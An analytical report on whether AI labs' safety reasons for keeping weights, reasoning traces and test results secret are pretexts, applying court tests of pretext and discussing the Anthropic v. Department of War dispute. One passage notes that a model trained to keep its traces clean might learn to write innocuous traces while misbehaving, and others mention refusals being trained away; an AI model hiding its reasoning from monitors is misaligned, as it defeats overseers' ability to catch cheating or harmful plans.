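# Testing whether AI labs' safety reasons for secrecy are pretexts

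## What AI labs keep secret, what reasons they give, and what a pretext is

AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They sell access to these models and publish a good deal about them, but they withhold the files that make up a model, the methods used to build it, the full text it writes while working on a problem, and many results of their own safety tests. Labs often say that disclosure would endanger the public. This report calls a statement a secrecy claim if it says that withholding a particular item prevents a particular harm. Secrecy also keeps rivals from copying a product and critics from examining it, so outsiders have reason to ask whether the lab withholds the item because of the feared harm. The safety reason is a pretext if that harm is not why the lab withholds the item.

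AI companies have recently become less open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they reveal about their data, models and business. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The comparison is rough because the researchers changed many of the questions and added companies. But some firms did stop disclosing information they had published before. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training, but left out both figures in 2025.

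### Weights, internals and reasoning traces

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which software adjusts repeatedly during training until the model produces useful output. A leading model's weights fill a file of several terabytes, according to Toner (2026), *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Helen Toner runs the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. A thief who copied the file would have the model's abilities without needing the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into it.

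Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the lab cannot watch or stop them, and can alter it by training it further. A hospital could adapt it for medical notes without sending patients' data to anyone, but a criminal could also train it to stop refusing requests. Models whose weights anyone can download are called "open-weight". Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek have released such models, and OpenAI released two in August 2025, but the leading American labs do not release the weights of their strongest models.

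Model internals are a model's architecture (its design), the details of its training, and the activity inside it as it runs. Toner calls the design and training know-how "algorithmic secrets" and notes that one may fit in a single sentence and leave with an employee who changes jobs. A competitor could use such a secret to build a better model sooner. A researcher who knew what data went into training could check whether the lab had filtered out material on biological weapons or used books without permission. Attackers are also interested in model internals. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that malicious users may study open-weight models to find flaws that similar closed models share.

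A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. For example, a model repairing a faulty program may write out several guesses about the fault and reject most of them before it replies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says in its *Issue Brief* (2026) on distillation that companies typically obscure the full trace from users. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, complains that users pay for this text and need it to notice when an automated job is going wrong, before it does damage. O’Shei grants that traces are an imperfect record, and they may be becoming less informative. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reports that a new technique leads OpenAI's Astra model to reveal less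 of its "thinking".

Competitors want traces for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. The copier sends the stronger model many questions and trains a weaker model on the questions and answers. If the copier also has the traces, the weaker model can learn the steps as well as the results. Labs distil their own models to make cheaper versions, as Google does to make its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, but they object when rivals distil them. Toner told the Senate that Anthropic had counted more than 16 million exchanges, through over 24,000 accounts, that it attributed to three Chinese companies. Toner added that distillation cannot reproduce a whole model. It speeds up or replaces some stages of training, and it is not publicly known how much the Chinese companies have gained from it.

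### The safety reasons

The most straightforward reason for withholding weights is to prevent misuse. A lab that runs a model on its own computers can refuse a request for malware, watch for suspicious customers and close their accounts. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that developers lose these powers once they release the weights. A model's refusals also come largely from training, and further training can undo them. Bengio and colleagues describe this as much easier with an open-weight model than with a closed one. Release is also irreversible, because nobody can recall the copies people have already saved, even if a website takes down its own.

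The argument also covers secrecy about how a lab stores and guards its weights, because they could be stolen. Stolen weights would carry the same risks as released ones, and a thief would have no reputation or customers to lose. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025. But Toner told the Senate that in 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information on how the company develops its technology.

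Labs also present distillation as a safety problem, which gives them a safety reason for hiding traces. A copied model may have the original's skill at hacking but not its training to refuse. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) makes this argument about distillation in general, and OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) applies it to exact traces. The mechanism is plausible, and the Frontier Model Forum's brief explains it at some length, but the brief does not measure how much dangerous ability a copy retains. The Forum's members are also companies that stand to lose business to the copies.

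Labs have a reason to keep details of their safeguards secret, which is that the details could help attackers. A published list of the phrases a filter catches, for example, would help people write around it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says one reason developers may publish less about their systems' risks is that criminals and state actors, who already misuse AI, could use the details to break its safeguards.

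Another reason for secrecy applies only to traces. Labs read traces for signs that a model is cheating on a task or planning something harmful, and this works only while the model writes candidly. If customers saw every trace, the lab would be under pressure to train the model to keep offensive or embarrassing text out of them. The model might then learn to write clean traces while behaving as badly as before. OpenAI has given a version of this argument among its reasons for hiding traces. The argument is much stronger against showing traces to the public than against showing them to an auditor, who would not mind offensive text.

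### Other motives for the same secrecy

Competition would lead even a company with no interest in safety to hide its weights and traces, because it sells access to the weights and rivals could use the traces to shorten their own work. Safety arguments can also help a lab compete by influencing regulation. Axios notes that labs with closed models stand to gain from tighter scrutiny of open ones, and critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, have warned of "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies in the name of the public. Safety research can have commercial value too. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an openly speculative essay, suggests that a lab may keep a safety technique to itself so that corporate customers see it as "the only safe lab".

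Legal exposure matters most for training data. Developers gather much of this data from the internet, and it includes copyrighted works and personal information, so publishing it gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) reports that legal uncertainty has already reduced the amount of training data that developers share. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy about their data, including security and the protection of intellectual property, but add that this secrecy can also conceal the use of unlicensed material.

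A lab that withholds an embarrassing test result can also have a respectable security reason for doing so. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that disclosing details of a lab's monitoring could create security problems and damage its reputation, and that developers may be reluctant to publish tests that show their safeguards are weak.

A company may also keep information private because disclosure takes staff time, or because it has never decided to disclose. These reasons get less attention than they should. When the researchers behind the transparency index asked companies for reports in 2024, the companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions, so they had evidently been withholding some facts that they did not much mind publishing. In 2025, Wan and colleagues again found considerably higher scores among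 companies that prepared their own reports.

These motives apply more to some items than to others. Toner compared the trade secrets that labs most need to protect with the information that the public most needs, such as results of risk tests, the goals that labs train their models to pursue, and why a lab considers its precautions sufficient. The two lists hardly overlap, and Toner concluded that concerns about intellectual property "must not be used as an excuse" for withholding information about risks. A safety reason is therefore initially more credible for keeping weights secret than for withholding a whole set of test results, because a lab could often black out the dangerous details and publish the rest.

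### What a pretext is

A pretext is a stated reason that did not determine the decision it is used to justify. Whether a company's stated reason for secrecy is a pretext depends on why the company acted, and several other faults and circumstances can look like a pretext to outsiders.

A lab's safety reason can be mistaken without being a pretext. If a lab withholds a test because its staff believe that publishing it would help people make a toxin, and chemists later show that it would not, the lab still withheld the test for the reason it gave.

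A lab can exaggerate a real safety concern. For example, its researchers may have expected a disclosure to cause moderate trouble, while its press office described the likely result as "catastrophic". That word overstates the danger the researchers expected, but their concern still drove the decision to keep the information secret.

Pretext is harder to judge when motives are mixed, since a lab may hide traces because it fears both misuse and rivals. Courts in such cases use the same-decision test, which checks whether the decision would have been the same without the suspect motive. If the lab would have hidden the traces even without rivals, safety was reason enough, and the stated reason holds but is incomplete. If it would have published them, safety alone was not enough. Safety was still a real part of the reason if neither motive would have been enough alone, but a statement that mentions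 only safety is then misleading because it omits the other motive.

A good reason can also be profitable. Toner calls models the "crown jewels" of AI companies, and the security that protects the public from a stolen model also protects the company's investment. Honest and dishonest labs would both profit from that security, so the profit alone shows that another motive was available but not which motive the lab acted on.

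Examining a secrecy claim means asking whether the harm is real and whether it is why the lab withholds the item. Suppose a lab refuses to release the weights of an older model and says that criminals would use it to write malware. Criminals might well do so, but the reason is a pretext if the executives who made the decision never discussed malware and kept the weights because customers were still paying for the model. If the executives instead discussed only malware, at a time when anyone could download a better model for free, their reason is sincere but the secrecy prevents nothing. Technical evidence about what criminals can do settles whether the harm is real. Establishing the motive requires evidence about the company, such as its memos, the timing of its decisions and its treatment of similar items.

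### Why outsiders start at a disadvantage

The lab holds most of the evidence on both questions. Bengio and colleagues point out that its staff know what data they used, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests. The lab never shares much of this with outsiders. An outsider who doubts that a set of traces is dangerous would need to see them to say why.

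Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, found the same problem in lawsuits over AI and other automated systems. A person who asks for access must first justify the request, and the justification depends on facts that only access would reveal. Their review covers 24 American proceedings in which someone sought the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence by estimating probabilities. Courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them. The request succeeded in *State v. Pickett* (New Jersey, 2021), where the defence had an unusual advantage because it could point to FST, a program based on the same method. An audit of FST's code had uncovered a design choice that nobody could have found in the documentation and that later proved to overstate the likelihood of guilt. The auditors had the code only because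 a judge in an earlier case had ordered its disclosure.

The *Pickett* court also noted that TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies offered in its support. Claims about the danger of releasing weights and traces often have a similar weakness, since labs run many of the relevant experiments on models that nobody else can examine. Cen and colleagues suggest that researchers can get round some refusals, because one kind of access can sometimes replace another. A researcher without a model's internals may learn nearly as much from user logs, enough computing power and permission to send the model many questions.

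Outside a lawsuit, no general rule in the United States requires a private company to explain why it keeps its weights or traces secret. Toner told the Senate that companies share or withhold information about the progress of AI at their own discretion. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity" in key areas and recommended a policy of "trust but verify". California has since passed a law that requires some disclosures from the largest developers but lets them redact parts.

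In other fields, judges have had decades to learn which facts show that a stated reason is false. An American employer facing a discrimination suit must usually give a reason for dismissing the worker, and a government agency must usually give reasons for its decisions. A journalist, researcher or investor can use judges' methods to question an AI lab, but cannot order it to hand over its memos, and a lab that declines to answer has usually broken no law.

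## How courts decide whether a stated reason is the real one

Courts use different tests for pretext. A judge reviewing a government decision usually presumes that the officials acted properly, and wants strong evidence before inquiring into their motives. In a job discrimination case, a jury may infer a hidden motive from much weaker evidence. When a decision had several motives, some courts ask whether the suspect one changed the outcome, and others ask whether it was the main one. An outsider who doubts a lab's safety reason can borrow any of these tests, but the result may depend on which one they choose.

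### The census citizenship question

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), five of the nine Supreme Court justices rejected a cabinet secretary's explanation because they did not believe it. Justice Clarence Thomas, who dissented, wrote that the Court had never before set aside an agency's action solely for that reason.

On 26 March 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross, whose department includes the Census Bureau, announced in a memo that the 2020 census would ask every household about citizenship. The Bureau had recommended using existing government records instead, and predicted that the question would cut responses from noncitizen households by 5.1%. The only reason the memo gave for going ahead was a December 2017 letter from the Department of Justice, which asked for citizenship data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, a 1965 law that protects minority voters.

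Eighteen states and several cities and campaign groups sued. In June 2018 the government gave the trial court the administrative record, the documents the decision-maker considered. Shortly afterwards it added a memo in which Ross disclosed that he had been considering the question since early 2017 and that his department had asked whether Justice would request it. The plaintiffs argued that the record was incomplete, and the government agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal material.

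The justices learned from those pages and later testimony that Ross began work on the question about a week after taking office. Nothing in the record connects that early work with the Voting Rights Act. Ross's policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question, but thought his own job was to "find the best rationale". The director tried to get the Department of Homeland Security and the office that runs the immigration courts to request the question, though neither enforces the Voting Rights Act. Justice's civil rights division showed interest only after Ross had contacted the Attorney General directly, and Commerce staff and advisers contributed heavily to its letter. After sending the letter, Justice declined to talk with the Census Bureau about other ways of getting the data.

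Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, accepted that no single step was improper. A new secretary may arrive with a policy in mind, ask other departments for support and have lawyers work on the justification. But Ross had described a routine request from another department, and the documents showed that Commerce had gone to great lengths to get a department to make the request. Roberts wrote that the sole stated reason "seems to have been contrived".

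The Court returned the decision to Ross's department for a better explanation. A different majority of five, again including Roberts, found a citizenship question constitutional and a reasonable choice on the evidence, so Ross could have tried again with a true reason. But the administration gave up in July 2019, and the census went ahead without the question.

The ruling is a weaker precedent than it looks because, as *The Census and the Constitution* (2020) points out, the government had conceded in the lower court that a pretextual decision would have to be sent back to the department. The justices therefore never had to decide whether the law forbids pretext, and a later government could contest the point.

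Roberts also kept pretext hard to prove. Courts normally judge an agency on the record it had and the explanation it gave at the time, not on reasons it thinks of later. They let challengers question officials or search for further documents only after a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". The trial judge, Jesse Furman, had allowed such a search based on four facts: Ross favoured the question when he took office, the Justice Department had not asked for better data until Ross approached it, Ross overruled his own experts, and he declined to order more testing. Roberts held that these facts did not justify the order when Furman made it, but that the 12,000 pages later largely did. Even with a full record, a court may not reject an agency's reason merely because the agency had other, unstated motives. Ross lost because the Voting Rights Act had played an insignificant part in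 the decision and he had offered no other reason.

An outsider who held a lab to this standard would need a great deal of evidence. Suppose a lab says it keeps a model's weights secret to prevent their use for malware. Proof that the chief executive had always opposed open weights and had overruled researchers who wanted to publish would not be enough, because similar facts about Ross did not even justify a search for documents. A message asking the safety team to write up a malware risk after the executives had already decided would be much stronger evidence. A lab that named both malware and competition would be very hard to fault, even if malware had hardly mattered, because one of its stated reasons would be true.

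### The case for believing Ross

Thomas, joined by Justices Neil Gorsuch and Brett Kavanaugh, thought the evidence showed at most that Ross had several reasons. He saw an innocent explanation for each suspicious fact. The policy director may have approached Homeland Security because citizenship data are useful for immigration policy. A senior Justice Department lawyer drafted the letter, and five others reviewed it. The department had little to gain from meeting with Bureau staff when the meeting's purpose was to talk it out of the request. After hearing from the Bureau, Ross had also changed his plan from simply adding the question to combining it with government records, which he would have had no need to do if he were only pretending to deliberate.

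Thomas held that an agency's stated reason could be a pretext only if it "did not factor at all" in the decision. He accepted that a distrustful judge could connect the facts into a "conspiracy web", but said the same was true of almost any important decision. His example was the 2015 federal order on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. Republican Senate staff had accused the regulator of bending to White House pressure, on evidence Thomas considered strikingly similar to that in the case before him.

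Thomas's warning applies especially to AI labs. Nearly every secrecy decision at a lab has a commercial benefit and is opposed by at least one employee, so a critic can almost always assemble a suspicious story. An investigator can guard against this by writing down the most plausible innocent explanation of each fact and counting how many of them would have to be true together. In the census case, the innocent account required many such explanations to be true.

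Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for four justices, agreed that Ross's reason was a pretext but would have struck down the decision even without that finding. The Bureau had estimated that the question would lead about 630,000 more households not to respond, and Breyer thought the evidence showed that it would also make the citizenship data less accurate. An outsider who cannot get a lab's memos can still make this kind of argument, because it needs no proof of motive.

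### Job discrimination cases

Employers seldom write down that they dismissed someone because of race. In *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), the Supreme Court therefore devised a series of steps for proving discrimination from indirect evidence. The aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas had laid off Percy Green, a Black mechanic. He joined a protest that blocked roads to its factory, and the company later cited the protest when it turned him down for an advertised job.

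Under the sequence, Green first showed that he belonged to a racial minority and was qualified, and that the company had rejected him and kept looking for people with his qualifications. The company then had to give a lawful reason. In response, Green could try to show that the reason was a pretext, for instance by proving that the company had kept or rehired white workers who had done something equally serious. Courts call these workers comparators, and judges make a similar comparison when they suspect that a prosecutor has removed a juror because of race.

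*Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981) requires the employer to produce evidence of a reason clear enough for the worker to contest, but not to prove that the reason was the true one. The worker bears the burden of persuasion throughout, and can meet it with evidence of a discriminatory motive or by showing that the employer's explanation is not believable.

A court that disbelieves an employer's explanation may find discrimination but does not have to, because the employer may have lied to hide something embarrassing but lawful. The Supreme Court set this rule by five votes to four in *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993). Melvin Hicks, a Black supervisor at a Missouri halfway house, was officially dismissed for breaking rules. The trial judge found that this was not the real reason, since colleagues had got away with worse, but thought the motive might have been personal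 dislike rather than race.

In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000), a company said it had dismissed Roger Reeves, aged 57, for keeping poor attendance records. Reeves offered evidence that the records were accurate, and a jury found that the company had dismissed him because of his age. An appeals court threw out the verdict, but the Supreme Court restored it. The Court held that the basic facts of a discrimination claim, plus good evidence that the employer's explanation was false, can be enough for a jury to find discrimination without separate proof of motive. The employer is in the best position to say why it acted, so if it gives a false reason, a jury may reasonably suspect that the real one was unlawful. The inference can still fail, for example if the evidence clearly shows that the employer had some other lawful reason.

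*Hicks* and *Reeves* help separate the accusation that a lab gave a false reason from the accusation that it was hiding a particular motive. Evidence that nobody at a lab took a malware risk seriously undermines the lab's claim that it withheld weights because of that risk, but does not establish that it was protecting its revenue. The lab might have been worried about a copyright suit, or might never have considered release. An employment court needs to know the real reason, since giving a false one is not itself discrimination. A journalist who asks only whether the lab told the truth can stop once the stated reason has been disproved.

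The sequence only partly applies to labs. An employer that stays silent after the worker has proved the basic facts will lose the case, whereas a lab can refuse to comment and lose only some goodwill. The first step is also weaker for labs, because most companies keep their product designs secret, while rejecting a qualified applicant and continuing to advertise the job requires an explanation. Suspicion becomes reasonable when a lab withholds something that it used to publish, or that similar firms publish without apparent harm.

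American courts are now arguing about how rigidly to apply the sequence. The Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2026) describes a unanimous June 2025 ruling that courts may not require more evidence from workers because they belong to a majority group. In the same case Thomas, joined by Gorsuch, criticised the pretext step for requiring workers to prove too much, although he had wanted more proof of pretext in the census case. According to Bloomberg Government's *Two Justices Back Critics of Pretext in Job Discrimination Test*, Thomas wrote that the step "demands more than the text of Title VII", the main federal law against job discrimination.

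The federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama has loosened the test. On 5 December 2025, Judge Tjoflat (2025), writing for the court in *Ismael v. Roundtree*, revived the claim of Ahmed Ismael, who said his employer had dismissed him for objecting to discrimination. The trial judge had ended the case because Ismael had not proved that the employer's explanation was a pretext. Constangy's *The erosion of McDonnell Douglas*, a law firm's note for employers, explains that judges must instead consider all the evidence together, including the timing of the dismissal, inconsistent explanations, departures from normal procedure and the treatment of comparable employees. The court calls such a collection of evidence a "convincing mosaic".

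The Supreme Court has so far left the older sequence in place. It declined to overrule *McDonnell Douglas* in January 2026, according to Nelson Mullins' *The U.S. Supreme Court Rejects the Opportunity to Overturn McDonnell Douglas* (2026), and in May and October it turned down further requests to revisit the case. Another petition, by Mays and Biggerman (2026) in *Shelton v. Cuyahoga Metropolitan Housing Authority*, asks the Court to overrule it. For someone investigating a lab, the mosaic is more practical, because outsiders rarely find one document that disproves a safety reason but can often establish when a lab changed its policy, how its explanations have varied and what it did with similar items.

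### Sincere mistakes

In employment cases, the honest-belief rule protects employers who make sincere mistakes. A judge asks whether the employer believed its reason when it acted. In *Kariotis v. Navistar* (1997), Navistar dismissed an employee on leave after knee surgery because it had filmed her moving about and concluded that she was faking. The company had not consulted her doctor, and the federal appeals court in Chicago was unimpressed by its investigation. Navistar still won because there was no good evidence that its managers disbelieved the reason they gave.

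The appeals court in Cincinnati applies a stricter version. In *Smith v. Chrysler* (1998), it held that an employer must point to particular facts that it had at the time and reasonably relied on. The employer's investigation need not be perfect, but it is not enough for the employer to simply say it was sincere.

The difference matters if, for example, a lab withholds a list of its training data because its staff fear that the list would help people build weapons. Under the Chicago version, an outsider would have to show that the staff did not really believe this, which is nearly impossible without their private messages. Under the Cincinnati version, the outsider can ask what evidence the lab had when it decided. This might be a test result, a report of an attack or a specialist's assessment, and an honest lab should find it easy to describe in general terms. If the lab had no evidence,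 its staff may still have been sincere, but the public has no reason to rely on their belief.

Even the stricter version misses a common kind of bias. People easily believe what benefits them, so a lab's executives may persuade themselves that the profitable policy is also the safe one. A court would treat that belief as honest. Asking what evidence the lab had helps somewhat, because a biased executive is likely to have accepted weaker evidence for secrecy than for disclosure.

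### Decisions with several motives

The same-decision test comes from *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977). Fred Doyle, an Ohio teacher without tenure, had told a radio station about a school memo on teachers' dress and made obscene gestures at pupils. The school board cited both incidents when it refused to renew his contract. The Supreme Court held that Doyle had to show that the call to the radio station, which was constitutionally protected speech, was a substantial or motivating factor in the decision. The board could still win by proving that it would have dropped him without the call, so that protected speech would not save the job of a teacher who was about to lose it for misconduct.

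The European Convention on Human Rights lets governments restrict certain rights, but only for approved purposes. In *Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights held that a restriction with both proper and improper purposes breaches this rule if the improper one is predominant. The case concerned a former Georgian prime minister who was in custody awaiting trial. The court accepted that the authorities had arrested him for a proper purpose. Some seven months later, officials secretly took him from his cell to the chief prosecutor, who pressed him for information about a predecessor's death and a former president's finances. By nine votes to eight, the court found that extracting information had become the main purpose of the detention.

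These tests can give opposite answers about the same decision. For example, a lab's executives might be deciding whether to hide their model's reasoning traces from users. Hiding them would prevent some misuse and slow rivals, but would annoy customers. The executives score each effect and hide the traces if the two benefits together outweigh the annoyance. The table shows what happens under two sets of scores.

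| | Mostly safety | Mostly competition |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit from preventing misuse | 8 | 11 |
| Benefit from slowing rivals | 4 | 30 |
| Cost in annoyed customers | 10 | 10 |
| Decision | Hide (12 exceeds 10) | Hide (41 exceeds 10) |
| Decision without the competitive motive | Show (8 is below 10) | Hide (11 exceeds 10) |
| Same-decision test | Lab fails | Lab passes |
| Predominant-purpose test | Lab passes | Lab fails |

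When safety is the larger motive, it accounts for two thirds of the benefit but isn't enough to justify the decision, so the lab also needed the competitive motive. The executives would have hidden the traces for safety alone when competition is the larger motive, even though they care almost three times as much about rivals as about misuse.

Which test to use depends on the question. A regulator who wants to know whether a lab would have shown users the traces if it hadn't feared rivals needs the same-decision test. A journalist checking the claim "we hide traces for safety" wants to know the lab's main reason, and the predominant-purpose test is closer to what readers would take that claim to mean. In 1991, Congress chose an even stricter rule for most job discrimination cases. An employer breaks the law if race was a motivating factor at all, and proving that it would have made the same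 decision anyway only limits what the worker can recover. Few secrecy claims by commercial companies would survive that rule, but the rule is better suited to motives the law forbids than to ordinary competition.

No real lab keeps such a table, so an outsider has to estimate the numbers from the lab's conduct. For the same-decision test, the best evidence is a case with no competitive motive, such as a retired model that no longer earns money. If the lab still hides that model's traces, safety may be enough of a reason by itself. The predominant-purpose test depends more on internal documents, and the European judges also consider how reprehensible the hidden purpose is, which makes their verdict hard to predict. One advantage of their test is that it allows for changes in purpose. A lab may have withheld a model's weights out of real fear one year and kept them secret two years later mainly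 because they were valuable.

### Whether pretext should matter at all

Legal scholars disagree about whether it matters that an agency's stated reason is not its real one, if the stated reason is a good one. Murray (2020), in *Reconceptualizing Pretext's Role in Administrative Law*, argues that it does not. Murray imagines that the federal broadcasting regulator bans shirtless men from television and gives sensible reasons about protecting children, when its real aim is to please religious voters. Murray thinks the ban should stand because the law requires the agency to give an adequate reason, not to be motivated by it. Murray adds that a rule against pretext would encourage agencies to disguise their motives more carefully. Murray would have courts use pretext only as they do in employment cases, as further evidence that the agency acted on something the law forbids, such as race.

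Cass worries in *Motive and Opportunity* that judges who decide cases by motive have more room to interfere with choices that the law gives to officials, because motives are complicated and hard to discover. This objection is stronger when many people make a decision together, since they may agree on an action for different reasons.

Thorlin (2021), in *Can Agencies Lie?*, concedes that agencies have no single intent and that before 2019 they were tacitly allowed to lie. In a 1985 case, for instance, a court upheld a vehicle safety rule even though it said that part of the agency's analysis looked like the work of someone who had no idea what he was talking about. Thorlin still defends judicial review of pretext, because Congress gives agencies power for their expertise, and an agency that lies about why it acted has not used that expertise in the way that justifies the power. Thorlin would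 let challengers search for more evidence after an initial showing of bad faith, and would have judges overturn a decision if the agency's explanation proved to be a pretext.

*Honesty in Reason* (Flesch 2022) gives an example of how a false reason harms the people affected. The Department of Labor proposes a minimum wage of $20 an hour, citing living costs and inequality. Small businesses write in to argue that the rule will not help with either. It later emerges that technology executives had lobbied for the rule to drive out small competitors. The small business owners had one chance to object, and they used it to rebut reasons that were not behind the decision.

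Candour matters more for AI labs than for the agencies Murray discusses. Murray can tolerate a false reason from an agency because a court will check whether the reason is adequate, using a record the agency must provide. Nobody routinely checks a lab's secrecy claims this way, so the public has to rely on the lab's word. Murray's point that a hidden motive is not necessarily a forbidden one still applies to labs. A lab that openly kept information secret for competitive reasons would usually be within its rights. The legal risk comes from giving a false reason, because American securities and consumer protection laws prohibit some material deceptions of investors and customers.

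### Whether labs deserve the benefit of the doubt

Thomas would have resolved any remaining doubt in Ross's favour under the presumption of regularity, by which courts assume that officials have done their duty properly until someone shows otherwise. He based this on respect for an equal branch of government, whose officers swear to support the Constitution and must faithfully execute the laws. The presumption may also work against a lab that contests the government's own security rationale, as Anthropic did in *Anthropic v. Department of War*.

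None of Thomas's grounds applies to a private company. Its executives don't swear such an oath, and judges have no constitutional reason to defer to it. The closest equivalent in company law is the business judgment rule, under which courts presume that directors acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Directors who hide reasoning traces purely to protect revenue easily satisfy that rule, so it doesn't support their claim that they did it for safety.

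Anyone who calls a lab's stated reason a pretext is accusing people of dishonesty, often identifiable people who may be sincere, and should have to support that accusation. The lab should have to support its claim that disclosure would cause harm, because it made the claim and holds most of the evidence. If outsiders also had to presume that the claim was true, a lab could defeat almost any challenge by keeping its documents private.

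Thorlin proposes that an agency caught giving a pretext should lose the presumption of regularity and face stricter review if it tries to reissue the same rule. Similarly, if a lab has given a false safety reason for withholding one set of test results, outsiders have good grounds to ask for evidence before accepting the same reason for the next set. Those grounds are weaker if different people made the later decision, or if the lab is withholding something more plainly dangerous, such as the weights of a model that is good at hacking.

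## One security rationale before two courts: Anthropic v. Department of War

In March 2026 the US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", citing national security. Anthropic called this reason a pretext and sued in two courts. The judges were testing the government's reason, not a lab's, and neither case was about what Anthropic keeps secret. But the cases show how judges assessed a claim about the danger of an AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. A trial judge in California rejected the claim in August, and an appeals court in Washington accepted a closely related one in September.

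### The dispute

The American military had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The contract terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick a target and launch a strike by itself. In autumn 2025 the Department of War demanded a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance law had not been written with AI in mind. He also offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

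The press soon began covering the disagreement. On 24 February 2026 War Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei to accept the term by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Amodei refused, Hegseth said, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and told all military contractors to stop doing any business with the company. He signed the formal papers on 3 March.

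Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. It challenged the designation under section 3252, a military procurement law, and Trump's and Hegseth's orders of 27 February in the federal trial court in San Francisco. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, could review the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

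### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026). She found that the government had punished the company for its public statements, denied it a chance to respond and gone beyond what section 3252 allows. Citing the Supreme Court's census decision and several kinds of evidence, she also found that the government's security reason appeared to be a pretext.

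Lin first looked at the dates of the government's documents, and inferred that officials had built the record to justify a decision Hegseth had already made. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, dated 2 March, three days after Trump and Hegseth had announced their orders. Every other supporting document dated from 2 or 3 March or from the lawsuit itself, except a contractor's report of 26 February, which contained no evidence of the risks. The government replied that an official may begin with a preference, and cited *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which the Supreme Court had allowed this. But the agency in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering, whereas Michael produced his memo in one business day. He was also the Department's negotiator with Anthropic, and the Department's rules assigned the risk assessment to a different official,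 the under secretary for intelligence.

The main fear in Michael's memo, that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, also turned out to be unfounded. Anthropic's staff testified that the company cannot reach, change or switch off a model once it is on the Department's systems, and that the Department tests each new version before using it. The government offered no evidence to the contrary and conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

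The Department's explanation then changed. On 17 March Michael warned the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he mentioned only the risk in future updates, and government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the Department's "true concern". Lin counted the shift as evidence of pretext. It is weaker evidence than the dates, because an official who had sincerely misunderstood the technology would also drop the claim once corrected, and Lin called the original fear a "core misunderstanding". But Anthropic could easily have corrected it in February if anyone had asked, and a department that really feared sabotage had good reason to ask.

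The officials' own words were the most direct evidence of motive. In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had become unacceptable partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The memo matters more than the post because it was the official justification, and a company's press statements reveal little about whether its software is safe. The posts are also ambiguous. Trump and Hegseth both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military, which Lin took to mean public pressure because the private talks had been polite. But Trump complained about Anthropic's terms of service in the same sentence, so he may have meant the contract dispute.

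Lin also found the government's conduct inconsistent with a fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have made the military rely on the company he soon described as a danger to it. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model it was offering for cybersecurity, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it. The government submitted no evidence to explain why it wanted this help from a suspected saboteur. In Washington, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic made the similar point that the Department had banned its contractors from using Claude while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying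 it for up to six months.

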